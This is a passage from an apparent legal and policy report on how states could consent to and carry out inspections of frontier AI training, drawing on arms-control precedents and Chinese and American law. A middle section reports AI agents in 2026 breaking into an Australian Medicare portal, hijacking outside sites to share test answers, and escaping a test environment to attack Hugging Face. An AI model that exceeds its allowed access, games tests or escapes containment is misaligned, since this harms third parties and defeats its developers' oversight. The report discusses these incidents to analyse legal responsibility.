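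Consent must also come from the state whose rights are affected. Article 20 covers only the consent of states, so a company that invited foreign inspectors would still need its government's agreement before the inspectors could act as officials. If a data centre holds a third country's government records, the host state cannot waive their protection on its own.

### Consent under threat of sanctions

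Suppose the United States told a country to accept inspectors or lose its supply of advanced chips. The International Law Commission says that consent must be freely given and that coercion can invalidate it, and it refers to the law of treaties for guidance. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in breach of the UN Charter. This rule does not cover economic pressure. Developing countries tried to include economic pressure during the negotiations, but Western states objected, and the conference settled for a separate declaration condemning it.

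The judgment in *Nicaragua* also favours the state making the threat. The United States had stopped aid to Nicaragua, cut its import quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90% and imposed a trade embargo. The International Court of Justice did not regard these measures as a breach of the customary rule against intervention. It added that a state may end trade when it sees fit, unless a treaty or other specific legal obligation requires it to continue.

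This part of the judgment is hard to reconcile with the rest. The Court defined unlawful intervention as coercion over matters that a state may decide freely, and a state's armaments are such a matter. The judges explained in one sentence why the economic measures fell outside that definition. China and many developing countries consider unilateral sanctions unlawful and wouldn't accept that this sentence from 1986 settled the question.

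An inspection agreement is probably still valid if a state signed it under a threat to withhold chips. But coercion would be a poor start for an inspection system, which needs the host to admit inspectors, answer their questions and keep the cameras running. Sanctions by the UN Security Council would have a firmer legal basis, because member states agreed to obey the Council's decisions when they joined the UN. But the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, can each veto them.

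### Verification by hacking

A state could also break into a foreign data centre's network to read its training logs instead of negotiating access. Secretly sending an agent into the building would clearly violate the other state's territory, but governments disagree about whether entering only the network from abroad does too.

Nearly all states accept that sovereignty applies in cyberspace. They disagree about whether it is a rule in its own right, which a cyber operation can break, or only a principle behind other rules, such as the bans on force and coercive intervention. In 2018 the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that current law contained no specific rule for cyber activity beyond the ban on intervention. On this view, secretly reading a foreign company's logs is lawful because it does not coerce anyone.

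The American position is close to the British one. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, said in 2020 that state practice did not support a general ban on cyber operations in another state's territory without its consent. But American government lawyers have said that some operations could be unlawful even if they do not amount to a use of force.

France takes the opposite side. Its defence ministry said in 2019 that any unauthorised penetration of French systems by another state may breach French sovereignty. The 55-member African Union went further in 2024, declaring unauthorised access by a state unlawful, with no minimum level of harm required. China is on the same side as France and the African Union. Its 2021 paper forbids access to another state's infrastructure "without permission".

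The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by legal experts convened by the research centre CCDCOE, is often cited in support of this side. Its Rule 4 prohibits states from conducting cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. The experts agreed on this more easily than on what counts as a violation. They thought physical damage counted, and generally thought loss of functionality did too, but they couldn't agree about anything milder. They also thought peacetime cyber espionage was not unlawful in itself, although the method might be. Rule 4 therefore supports France on the principle, but the manual is closer to Britain on covert copying.

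The table applies each position to two hypothetical operations that the governments have not addressed themselves.

| Position | Secretly copying training logs | Disabling a training run |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Lawful unless it is coercive | Unlawful if it amounts to coercion |
| United States | Not unlawful in itself | Depends on the effects |
| France | May breach sovereignty | May breach sovereignty |
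| African Union | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| China | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| *Tallinn Manual 2.0* | Probably lawful if nothing stops working | Unlawful if equipment stops working, unclear if the run can simply restart |

The best analogy for the French side is the judgment in *Nicaragua*. The Court found that American aircraft had infringed Nicaragua's sovereignty by flying over it without permission, whether or not they caused damage. Britain could reply that treaties specifically protect airspace but not networks, and that governments hack each other constantly. But this hacking is weak evidence of a right to hack, since the governments involved usually deny it. Many more governments say that sovereignty is a rule than reject that view.

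A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that the victim of a violation may take to make the violator comply, so it requires that a violation has already happened. A state that hacked another to find out whether it was cheating might call the hacking a countermeasure, but it would not yet have evidence of a violation. If it found no violation, it would itself be the violator.

Governments could make an AI agreement without first settling this dispute. The parties could list the remote methods they allow one another and forbid the rest. Arms control treaties already protect satellites in roughly this way. With a list, the host would also not have to guess whether an intruder in its network was checking compliance or stealing the model.

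### Does a state owe other states an inspection?

Sovereignty also brings duties. Every state has an obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states, and this duty might seem to require inspection. The International Court of Justice stated the obligation in 1949, in a case about mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel that had damaged two British warships and killed more than forty sailors in October 1946. The court held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships.

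This duty became relevant to AI development in 2026, when AI agents broke into computer systems in other countries. An agent is a model with tools for taking actions such as browsing websites and running code. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses papers tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct the best-documented case. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurer, by making the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface. It then read parts of the internal program files and created a small test file on the server.

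OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed a mailbox for tip-offs from the public at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the access unauthorised but its impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

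*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that in May OpenAI agents also took over two outside sites, a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems, and used them to pass one another the answers to a test. OpenAI disclosed neither incident until outside researchers found them. In July its agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that OpenAI has since said its agents affected dozens of third parties.

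Governments that promote network sovereignty should find these incidents alarming. An American company's unfinished product entered an Australian government system, and Australia had no say in how the company tested it. A state that wants to keep foreigners out of its networks therefore has a good reason to want foreign AI developers inspected. This is a strong political argument for a treaty, but it does not show that states already have a duty to admit inspectors.

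The word "knowingly" creates a difficulty, because OpenAI itself does not seem to have noticed the Medicare breach until weeks later, and nothing suggests that the US government knew about it in June. Ignorance will become a weaker excuse with each incident. In the Corfu Channel case, the Court also said that a state cannot answer a complaint merely by pleading ignorance, and may have to explain what it did to find out. That supports a duty to investigate and reply, which the state's own officials can carry out.

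The harm may also have been too small to trigger the duty. The *Tallinn Manual* limits the duty to operations with serious adverse consequences for another state, and reading file names on a statistics portal hardly qualifies. Its experts also did not think that states had to monitor their networks in advance. Just Security, a legal website, says only that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow AI agents to be developed on their territory. The United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, and Britain both told the UN in 2021 that they did not see an established general duty of this kind in cyberspace.

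A duty of care would leave each state to choose its own means of meeting it, and the United States could first do much to improve its domestic law without foreign inspectors. According to *Media Monitor*, the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require developers to report only incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or that involve certain kinds of dangerous deception. OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the break-ins. It is also unclear whether the company committed a crime. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the law professor Ryan Calo doubts that a prosecution over the Hugging Face attack would succeed, because prosecutors would have to show that the company was at least reckless. Congress could require developers to isolate their tests and report every break-in, and could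 have officials warn the foreign government within days. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 would serve the same purpose.

The Corfu Channel case also shows that a state needs permission to collect evidence in another state's territory, even when it was the victim of a serious wrong there. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the channel for mines in Albanian waters without Albania's consent. Britain argued that it needed the mines as evidence. The Court held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty, and it warned that a right to intervene like this would be reserved for the most powerful states.

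### Servers under foreign authority

States have already given other governments authority over servers on their soil. In 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg signed an agreement on what Estonia calls a data embassy. Estonia keeps copies of important state databases in a government-run data centre in Luxembourg, so that it could keep functioning if it lost control of its systems at home or of its territory. The premises are inviolable, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter them without Estonia's permission. The site is still part of Luxembourg, which has promised not to use some of its powers there, much as Germany did at Kiel.

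By hosting Estonia's data embassy, Luxembourg gave up more in one respect than an inspection agreement would require. It barred its own police from a server room on its territory, whereas a state that accepts inspectors can keep its own officials in the room with them. But Luxembourg put none of its own secrets at risk, because the servers hold Estonian data, while AI inspectors would examine the host's most valuable technology. The data embassy is therefore good evidence that foreign authority over servers is compatible with sovereignty, but it gives little reason to expect that states will accept inspection.

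A data embassy could serve as a model for the neutral data centre that would repeat segments of training runs. The parties could make the centre inviolable, so that the host's police could not seize the models inside. In 2025 Saudi Arabia proposed something similar on a commercial scale, with a draft law that would let foreign governments operate data centres in the kingdom under their own laws. Such arrangements also complicate inspection, because if a country's AI chips sit in an inviolable room abroad, the host cannot consent to an inspection on that country's behalf. An agreement would have to bind both states, because otherwise a country could hide a training run in its data embassy.

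### Can consent be hollow?

The *Wimbledon* is an awkward case to cite in an argument about free consent, because Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 under an Allied threat to resume the war. Such a threat could make a treaty void today, but in 1923 the Court enforced the treaty without asking how freely Germany had signed. *Clinching the Concept of Sovereignty*, a study of the judgment, argues that the Court avoided the tension between international rules and sovereignty by treating treaty-making as part of sovereignty. That criticism is fair, because a state can have every right to sign a treaty and still have no real choice about signing it.

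The United Nations' *Law of Treaties* (1952) repeats the principle from the *Wimbledon* case that making treaties is an exercise of sovereignty, but notes that protected states usually could not make their own because the protecting power did so on their behalf. Several of today's African Union members were protectorates at the time. Their governments have reason to be suspicious when a powerful country tells them that signing a treaty is an exercise of their sovereignty.

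A country that imports all its advanced chips could face a milder version of this. It would be free to reject an inspection treaty, but it might then lose access to the chips. The terms might also be unequal. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, the United States and China can each veto challenge inspections through their seats on the executive council. A country without a seat would have no veto. Its consent would be legally valid, but it could reasonably complain that it lacked an equal voice.

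Defenders of inspection can reply that a state may leave. Arms control treaties usually have a withdrawal clause, and the notice period in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only three months. Drafters need to include such a clause because the Vienna Convention generally doesn't let a state leave a treaty without one unless the parties meant to allow it. If a state is free to leave, it continues to consent by staying, so inspection doesn't take away its sovereignty permanently. This argument is weaker for a weak state, because a country that threatened to withhold chips unless it signed can also withhold them if it leaves.

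Inspectors would also still know what they had learned after a state withdrew. The treaty could require them to remove their equipment and destroy their records, but the state would have to trust that they had kept no copies. Inspection designs that release only hashes and results reduce this problem because they leave inspectors with less information to destroy.

The notice period is hard to set for AI. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s could repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B in under four months. A state that gave three months' notice could prepare its data and code while the inspectors were still there, start a forbidden run on the day they left, and have a finished model before the other states agreed on a response. A year's notice would give the other states more time, but it would also keep a government under inspection for a year after it decided the agreement was harming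 it.

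## Which intrusive inspections have states accepted before, and on what terms?

Before 1986, the Soviet Union treated foreign weapons inspectors as spies. In 1988 it let up to thirty Americans work outside one of its missile factories and measure the vehicles that came out. States have also admitted international inspectors to nuclear plants and chemical factories, on terms they negotiated in detail. In 2001 they failed to agree on similar inspections of biological facilities.

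### How the Soviet Union changed its mind

Western states have also refused inspection. In their history *Verification*, the Soviet diplomats Kokeyev and Androsov (1990) write that their government proposed on-site inspection in a draft treaty of March 1928, which most Western states rejected a year later. They also cite American instructions from 1926 that the United States would not tolerate inspection by foreign bodies or individuals.

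The United States and the Soviet Union switched positions on inspection once the United States had the atomic bomb. In June 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy to the UN in the Baruch Plan. According to Time, an international team would look for violations under the plan, and no state could veto its findings in the Security Council. The Soviet Union objected that such inspection was incompatible with national security. According to the UN record of a later debate, an opponent of the Soviet delegate Andrei Vyshinsky summarised Vyshinsky's argument as a demand for international control that left sovereignty intact.

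Moscow also had a practical motive. Kokeyev and Androsov say that it wanted to catch up in atomic research and saw the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American lead. In 1955 it rejected "Open Skies", President Eisenhower's proposal for aerial photography of each other's territory, because the pictures would have helped a much stronger American nuclear force find Soviet targets. An official history from the NRO, the American spy-satellite agency, says that until 1970 Soviet negotiators usually called any inspection before complete disarmament an excuse for espionage.

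The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections* reports that in January 1984 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, was still calling inspection "an excuse to peek through the neighbor's fence". In August 1986, at a 35-nation conference in Stockholm, the Soviet ambassador accepted mandatory inspections of military exercises. Lundin notes that the armed forces of several countries, not only the Soviet Union, had resisted the idea.

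The OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) set modest terms. A state that suspected an unannounced military exercise could send four inspectors, and the host had to admit them within 36 hours, even if it disputed the reasons for the request. But the host could keep them out of restricted sites, the visit ended after 48 hours, and no state had to accept more than three inspections a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, an official history, records only five such inspections in 1987.

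Kokeyev and Androsov credit the change to the politicians who came to power with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. They add that refusal had been understandable while the Soviet Union was weaker, but became "an anachronism" once it matched American nuclear strength around 1970. They were promoting the new policy, so their praise for it is weak evidence, but their admission about the old one is more credible. Parity can't be the whole explanation, since Moscow went on refusing for another fifteen years. Still, the Soviet case suggests why a country that believes it is behind might refuse AI inspectors, who would show its rival how far behind it was and where its chips were. In its access to advanced chips, China is closer to the Soviet Union's weaker position in 1955 than to its position of parity in 1986.

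### At the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 went much further than Stockholm. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction and confirmed that the bases had closed. Each side could also make 20 short-notice visits a year at first, and 10 a year in the last years.

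The inspection protocol, in a copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, set detailed rules to protect the host. Each side proposed up to 200 inspectors for a given type of inspection, and the other side could reject any of them. Escorts examined the inspectors' equipment on arrival and impounded anything that could serve another purpose. Inspectors could not operate a camera during site visits, so they asked an escort to take pictures with an instant camera, and each side kept a print. They could look inside a building or container only if it was large enough to hold a banned item, such as a missile stage or a launcher.

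The permanent monitors worked at Votkinsk, near the Urals, where the Soviet Union had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still assembled a permitted one with a similar stage. The Americans patrolled the fence and weighed and measured the larger vehicles leaving the plant. They could look inside a missile container eight times a year, but they had no right to enter the factory. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, owned by a private company, Hercules.

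Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in May 2001. By then, the United States had carried out 540 and the Soviet Union and its successors 311, according to the American envoy quoted in *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (International Information Programs, 2001). The two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

The United States had demanded inspection for forty years but grew nervous when the Soviet Union agreed to it. The Los Angeles Times (1987) noted that President Reagan, who had promised to reduce Soviet spying, might have to accept Soviet inspectors living permanently in the United States. That summer his government dropped its demand to inspect suspicious sites anywhere, and the INF Treaty allowed inspections only at declared and formerly declared facilities. Kokeyev and Androsov remark that countries that had once insisted on inspection were now asking for exceptions.

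The treaty let either side leave on six months' notice "in exercising their national sovereignty", according to NTI's *Treaty on the Elimination of Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles*. The United States left in August 2019, after accusing Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile. The dispute began years after inspections had ended, so no inspector had measured the missile.

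### Nuclear safeguards and the states they exempt

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires its members to put all their nuclear material under safeguards, the inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It exempts the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had tested nuclear weapons before 1967.

Ordinary IAEA safeguards resemble an audit. The state declares how much material it has at each plant, and inspectors compare the records with what they find. They use seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. They try to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, which the IAEA sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors normally go only to agreed points in a plant. The state can reject individual inspectors and require them to read sensitive design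 documents on its own premises instead of giving them copies.

Inspectors learn little about undeclared material by auditing what a state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had pursued a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA had visited regularly. The IAEA already had the right to request a "special inspection" elsewhere, but when it requested one in North Korea in 1993, the country refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

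In 1997 the IAEA's members responded with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that more than 140 states have brought into force. A state that accepts it also reports on nuclear research, uranium mines and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit any part of a nuclear site on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there, and can wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. The host may arrange managed access to protect commercial secrets. Brazil and Argentina have declined to sign, and Iran, which had applied the protocol provisionally, stopped in 2021.

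Inspectors can monitor centrifuge plants without needing to learn the machines' valuable design. In the early 1980s, the countries that owned or were developing centrifuge technology agreed with the IAEA that inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls within two hours of asking. That was too little time to rearrange the pipes to make weapons-grade uranium. Brazil tested this compromise in 2004, when it put screens around the centrifuges at its new Resende plant. After months of argument, the IAEA accepted an arrangement that let inspectors check the pipes and the uranium but hid most of each machine.

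The five nuclear-weapon states have all made "voluntary offers" to open some civilian plants to IAEA inspection. The offers were meant to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan, which feared that inspection would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. Each nuclear-weapon state lists which of its plants are eligible and can remove plants from the list. The IAEA, with its limited budget, inspects only a few of them. An article in the IAEA's own *Bulletin* referred to the NPT's "fundamental discriminatory aspects".

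China complained for years that the NPT favored states with nuclear weapons, and joined only in 1992, as one of those states. It had already joined the IAEA in 1984 and signed a voluntary offer agreement in 1988 to accept inspections at some civilian sites. Inspectors have since worked at a few of them, including an enrichment plant with Russian centrifuges. In 2002 China became the first of the five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT to bring an Additional Protocol into force, though its version mainly requires reports on nuclear dealings with states that have no nuclear weapons. China also published its civilian plutonium stocks each year, but stopped after the 2016 figures. It has generally kept its binding inspection commitments, which are narrow, but was easily able to end its voluntary reporting.

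### Managed access, step by step

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, is the best precedent for inspecting private industry. Before the pandemic, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visited about 240 commercial plants a year. For most plants, the state gets five days' notice and the visit lasts a day. The treaty also limits how many of these visits a country must accept each year, however large its chemical industry.

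Any OPCW member can also ask for a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's 41-state executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft AI treaty, by contrast, requires consensus for an inspection to go ahead. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is still not in force, requires 30 of 51 council votes in favour, a threshold China had pressed for.

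A challenge inspection then follows a timetable:

1. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands.
2. Within 12 hours of the landing, the host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
3. It brings the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours, and the team watches the exits.
4. The two sides negotiate over the boundary and over what the inspectors may see. The host must let them in no later than 108 hours after they landed.
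5. The inspectors have up to 84 hours on the site.

Inside the site, the host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to whether a listed substance is present. It may let the inspectors choose a set number of rooms at random instead of opening them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion by other means. British officials worked out many of these methods in the late 1980s through practice inspections at their own military sites.

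No state had requested a challenge inspection by 2025. Members may be afraid of wrongly accusing another state. In 1993, before the convention was in force, the United States claimed that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it but eventually let Saudi officials search the ship with American advisers present. They found no such ingredients, and the United States refused to apologise. Chinese diplomats have warned against the abuse of challenge inspections ever since.

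China's record with routine visits is much better. It joined the convention at the start, declared former chemical weapons production facilities and has one of the largest declared chemical industries. The Chinese government counted more than 90 inspections by 2005, and there have now been hundreds. OPCW teams also visit places where Japanese forces abandoned chemical weapons during the Second World War. Beijing evidently doesn't object to all foreign inspectors, but these visits don't show how it would react to a demand for entry to a site it wanted to hide.

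When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, it required that no sample collected in the United States leave the country for analysis. A 1998 law let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The convention gives members no such right, so a president who used this power would violate it. The ban on exporting samples prevents the OPCW from using its normal check, in which independent laboratories abroad analyse the same material. Any other member could claim the same exemptions, and an AI treaty that passed through the Senate would probably lead to similar ones.

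### The biological protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then built a huge secret programme to make them. In 1995 the members began to negotiate a protocol that would require declarations and allow visits to declared laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. By spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages.

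On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told other delegations that the United States would not accept the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, even with changes. He argued that it would not catch cheats, because the same equipment can grow a vaccine or a weapon and a laboratory can quickly remove the evidence. He also said visits would endanger the secrets of American biodefence programmes and companies. American drug makers had lobbied against random visits for the same reason.

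The European Union was willing to accept the compromise, but the United States was not alone in criticizing it. China, Iran and several other states wanted to keep negotiating from an older draft, and some of these states demanded an end to Western export controls on biological equipment. Mahley was right that laboratory visits would miss much, but the secrecy argument also protected activities that deserved scrutiny. Six weeks after his speech, *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that American officials disagreed about whether the convention allowed this.

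The negotiations never recovered. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but did not explain how it would work.

### What the hosts got in return

States have accepted inspectors when the agreement limited where they could go, what they could carry and what they could see.

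| Inspection | Where inspectors may go | How quickly | How the host protects secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Document | The area of a suspected military exercise | Into the country within 36 hours | Closes restricted sites |
| INF short-notice visit | Declared and formerly declared missile sites | Within nine hours of naming the site | Takes the photographs; opens only large spaces |
| Additional Protocol | Nuclear sites, and other places to take samples | 24 hours, or two during another visit | Covers equipment and agrees routes |
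| Chemical challenge inspection | Any place in the country | Up to 108 hours after landing | Covers equipment and logs off computers |

Rivals accepted inspection mainly because it was reciprocal. Soviet generals could tolerate Americans at Votkinsk because their own officers were in Utah. Reciprocity offers less to a state with little to inspect abroad, so the NPT instead offered its weaker members help with civilian nuclear power.

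Hosts can undermine inspections by using even sensible protections in bad faith. The right to reject individual inspectors is meant to keep out spies, but in 2023 Iran used it to exclude several of the IAEA's most experienced experts on uranium enrichment. A dispute about access can also end the agreement if the host has the right to leave, as North Korea threatened to do in 1993.

Political support for inspection may not last, even in countries that once demanded it. The Arms Control Association recalls that Vice President Dick Cheney called inspections "at best useless" shortly before UN inspectors returned to Iraq in 2002. Those inspectors found no active weapons programmes, and the United States invaded anyway. A government has less reason to admit inspectors if it expects its accuser to ignore a report that clears it.

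### Is AI enough like nuclear technology?

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. Belfield (2024) makes the most detailed case for the comparison in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He proposes an international agency to check national AI rules, and a separate agreement under which only states that pass the agency's checks could import advanced chips.

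Belfield argues that frontier training is easy to detect and measure because it needs expensive buildings and scarce chips. He finds the chip supply chain more concentrated than the nuclear one. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Inspectors could therefore focus on the 5 to 10 biggest developers. But he concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many sites, and both are already happening to some degree.

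Mauricio Baker, who later worked on the six-layer verification scheme, was cautiously optimistic in a 2023 study of nuclear verification. He thought states could reduce the foreseeable problems with AI to a size they had managed in nuclear arms control, if they first developed ways to check chips without exposing secrets.

Other scholars think the nuclear comparison misleads governments. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House argued in 2023 that the nuclear model would not work for AI. In 2025, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, called non-proliferation the wrong framework. They see AI as a general-purpose technology that most countries will want to use throughout their economies, which makes it more like electricity than a bomb.

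The critics are right about finished models. An audit can reveal the theft of 8 kilograms of plutonium because the plant has 8 kilograms less, but someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. INF inspectors could watch a crew cut up a missile and know that it was gone, but nobody can prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. The gate at Votkinsk worked because a missile stage is too large to smuggle out. A similar gate could control racks of chips, but not copies of a model.

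The timetables would also need to change. A connection of 100 gigabits per second could send Llama 3.1 405B abroad in just over a minute. A host with 108 hours to prepare for a chemical challenge inspection could send the model thousands of times. The host could not easily move 10,000 installed chips in that time, or hide their power supply and cooling towers. The precedents therefore fit a limit on training much better than a limit on possessing a model.

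Computation also leaves less evidence than material does. A wipe from a wall can reveal enriched uranium years later, whereas a finished training run leaves no visible trace on a chip. In this respect a data centre resembles the vaccine laboratories over which the biological protocol failed. Unlike a laboratory, however, a computer can keep an exact record of its work, which inspectors can use to repeat it. Managed access at a chemical plant lets the host log off its computers and cover them. At a data centre this would hide the only thing the inspectors had come to check, so negotiators could not simply copy the chemical rules and would need the more selective methods that researchers have designed for AI.

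The nuclear comparison is least helpful for deciding who gets inspected. The NPT applies its strictest checks to states without nuclear weapons and lets the five recognised nuclear-weapon states volunteer for inspection. An AI agreement on that model would require inspections in other countries but not at the American and Chinese data centres that train most frontier models. The INF Treaty is a better model for those two countries, because the United States and the Soviet Union opened the same kinds of sites to each other. But apart from the countries that hosted the missiles, no other states had a part in its inspections. Under a similar AI treaty between the United States and China, other countries would have to trust what the two governments told them.

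Private ownership is a smaller obstacle to inspection than it seems. Hercules had Soviet officers at its gate for years, and thousands of chemical companies have hosted OPCW inspectors. But those companies had less to lose than a frontier AI developer. An inspector at a fertiliser plant learns little that a competitor would pay for, while a developer's weights may be worth more than all its buildings. The developer would also not be a party to the treaty, so its government would need the legal power to make it admit inspectors.

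## Would Chinese and American law let a foreign inspector into a data centre?

Suppose the United States and China have ratified a treaty on frontier AI but have not yet changed any domestic law. An inspector from the treaty's new agency visits a data centre in Inner Mongolia and then one in Virginia, wanting at each site to enter the building, question engineers, read the training logs and take some records away. International law permits this because both governments have consented, but domestic law obstructs almost every step. Chinese law mainly protects the state against foreigners, while American law mainly protects the building's owner against the American government.

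### At the gate in Inner Mongolia

The inspection powers in Chinese law belong to Chinese agencies. Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, in CSET's translation, network operators must cooperate with lawful inspections by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and related departments. The CAC can also arrange spot checks of critical information infrastructure, meaning networks whose failure could severely endanger national security or the public interest. A foreign inspector would therefore have to come with Chinese officials who had the authority to get them in.

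The treaty would make this easy to arrange. Under a 1990 law on treaty-making, any treaty that conflicts with Chinese statutes must be ratified by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. The same committee passed the Data Security Law and the amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, so it could ratify the treaty and write the exceptions together. The owner of the data centre would have little chance of stopping an inspection in court.

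Inspection equipment would cause more trouble than inspectors. The Chinese government must review network products that may affect national security before an operator of critical infrastructure buys them, and a foreign-built gateway on every cable would be an obvious candidate for review. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), guidance from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, warns that back doors in chips and computing platforms could let attackers steal model weights or hijack training.

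### What could an engineer safely tell the inspector?

An engineer at a Chinese data centre may commit a serious crime by telling a foreign inspector how the company trained its latest model, if the answer contains a state secret. Under China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, secrets can include scientific and economic matters, and institutions may share them with foreigners only through official procedures. Unlawfully supplying them to a foreign organisation can bring a life sentence.

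Since a revision took effect in July 2023, the Counter-Espionage Law has covered classified material and also the theft or illegal provision, for a foreign organisation, of other documents and data that concern national security and interests. The law does not list these documents and data, and they could easily include frontier training methods. In March 2023, before the revision, the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American company that investigates firms and people for its clients, and detained five Chinese employees.

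A treaty would probably give inspectors something like diplomatic immunity, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. That would not protect the engineers they interview, who stay in China after the inspectors leave. Inspectors would learn little from staff who feared prosecution for answering honestly, so China would need to protect the staff too.

### Does Article 36 cover treaty inspectors?

An inspector who wants the logs must contend with Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021. According to DigiChina's translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), the article bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored in the mainland to foreign judicial or law-enforcement institutions without the approval of the competent Chinese authorities. Chinese authorities handle requests for data from such institutions according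 to Chinese law and China's treaties, or on the principle of equality and reciprocity.

China's Data Security Law defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, so it covers even a list of hashes. It also applies to multinational companies operating in China, as Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) points out. In serious cases, a company that breaks Article 36 risks a fine of up to 5 million yuan (about $735,000) and may lose its business licence.

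Article 36 probably does not cover an inspector employed by an international agency. The Chinese text refers to the judicial or law-enforcement institutions of a foreign country (*waiguo*), and an international agency does not belong to one. Cyber Policy Portal translates the phrase as "any overseas judicial or law enforcement body", which could include an agency, but DigiChina's "foreign countries" is closer to the original. The article's purpose also supports this reading. Chen (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, discusses it under blocking statutes, laws that stop companies from obeying foreign courts and regulators directly.

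Chinese officials use *zhifa*, the word for law enforcement, for the work of regulators as well as police, so an official of the US Commerce Department would probably count as foreign law enforcement. Article 36 would therefore apply more directly to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which puts an American inspector at each approved Chinese training run, than to a treaty with an international staff.

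In either case, Article 36 allows access with permission. Its first sentence provides for treaties, and the reference to reciprocity would let China admit American inspectors even without one. But that sentence concerns the authorities and the second binds companies, so a careful company would want written approval before opening its logs, whoever employed the inspector. One standing approval for everything within the treaty's terms would be enough.

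China has already made an arrangement of this kind. For years it refused to let the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American audit regulator, examine Chinese audit firms' working papers, citing sovereignty and state secrets. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. The two sides signed an agreement in August 2022, and that autumn more than 30 American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong reading the papers and questioning auditors. The board then said it had received full access. Chinese regulators passed on the papers and took part in the interviews, so Beijing could describe the process as cooperation between regulators.

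The audit case is good evidence that Article 36 won't block foreign inspection when the leadership wants a deal. It is weaker evidence about AI, because model weights are more valuable than audit papers, and companies can't bring a data centre to Hong Kong for inspection as they could the papers.

### Taking a copy out of China

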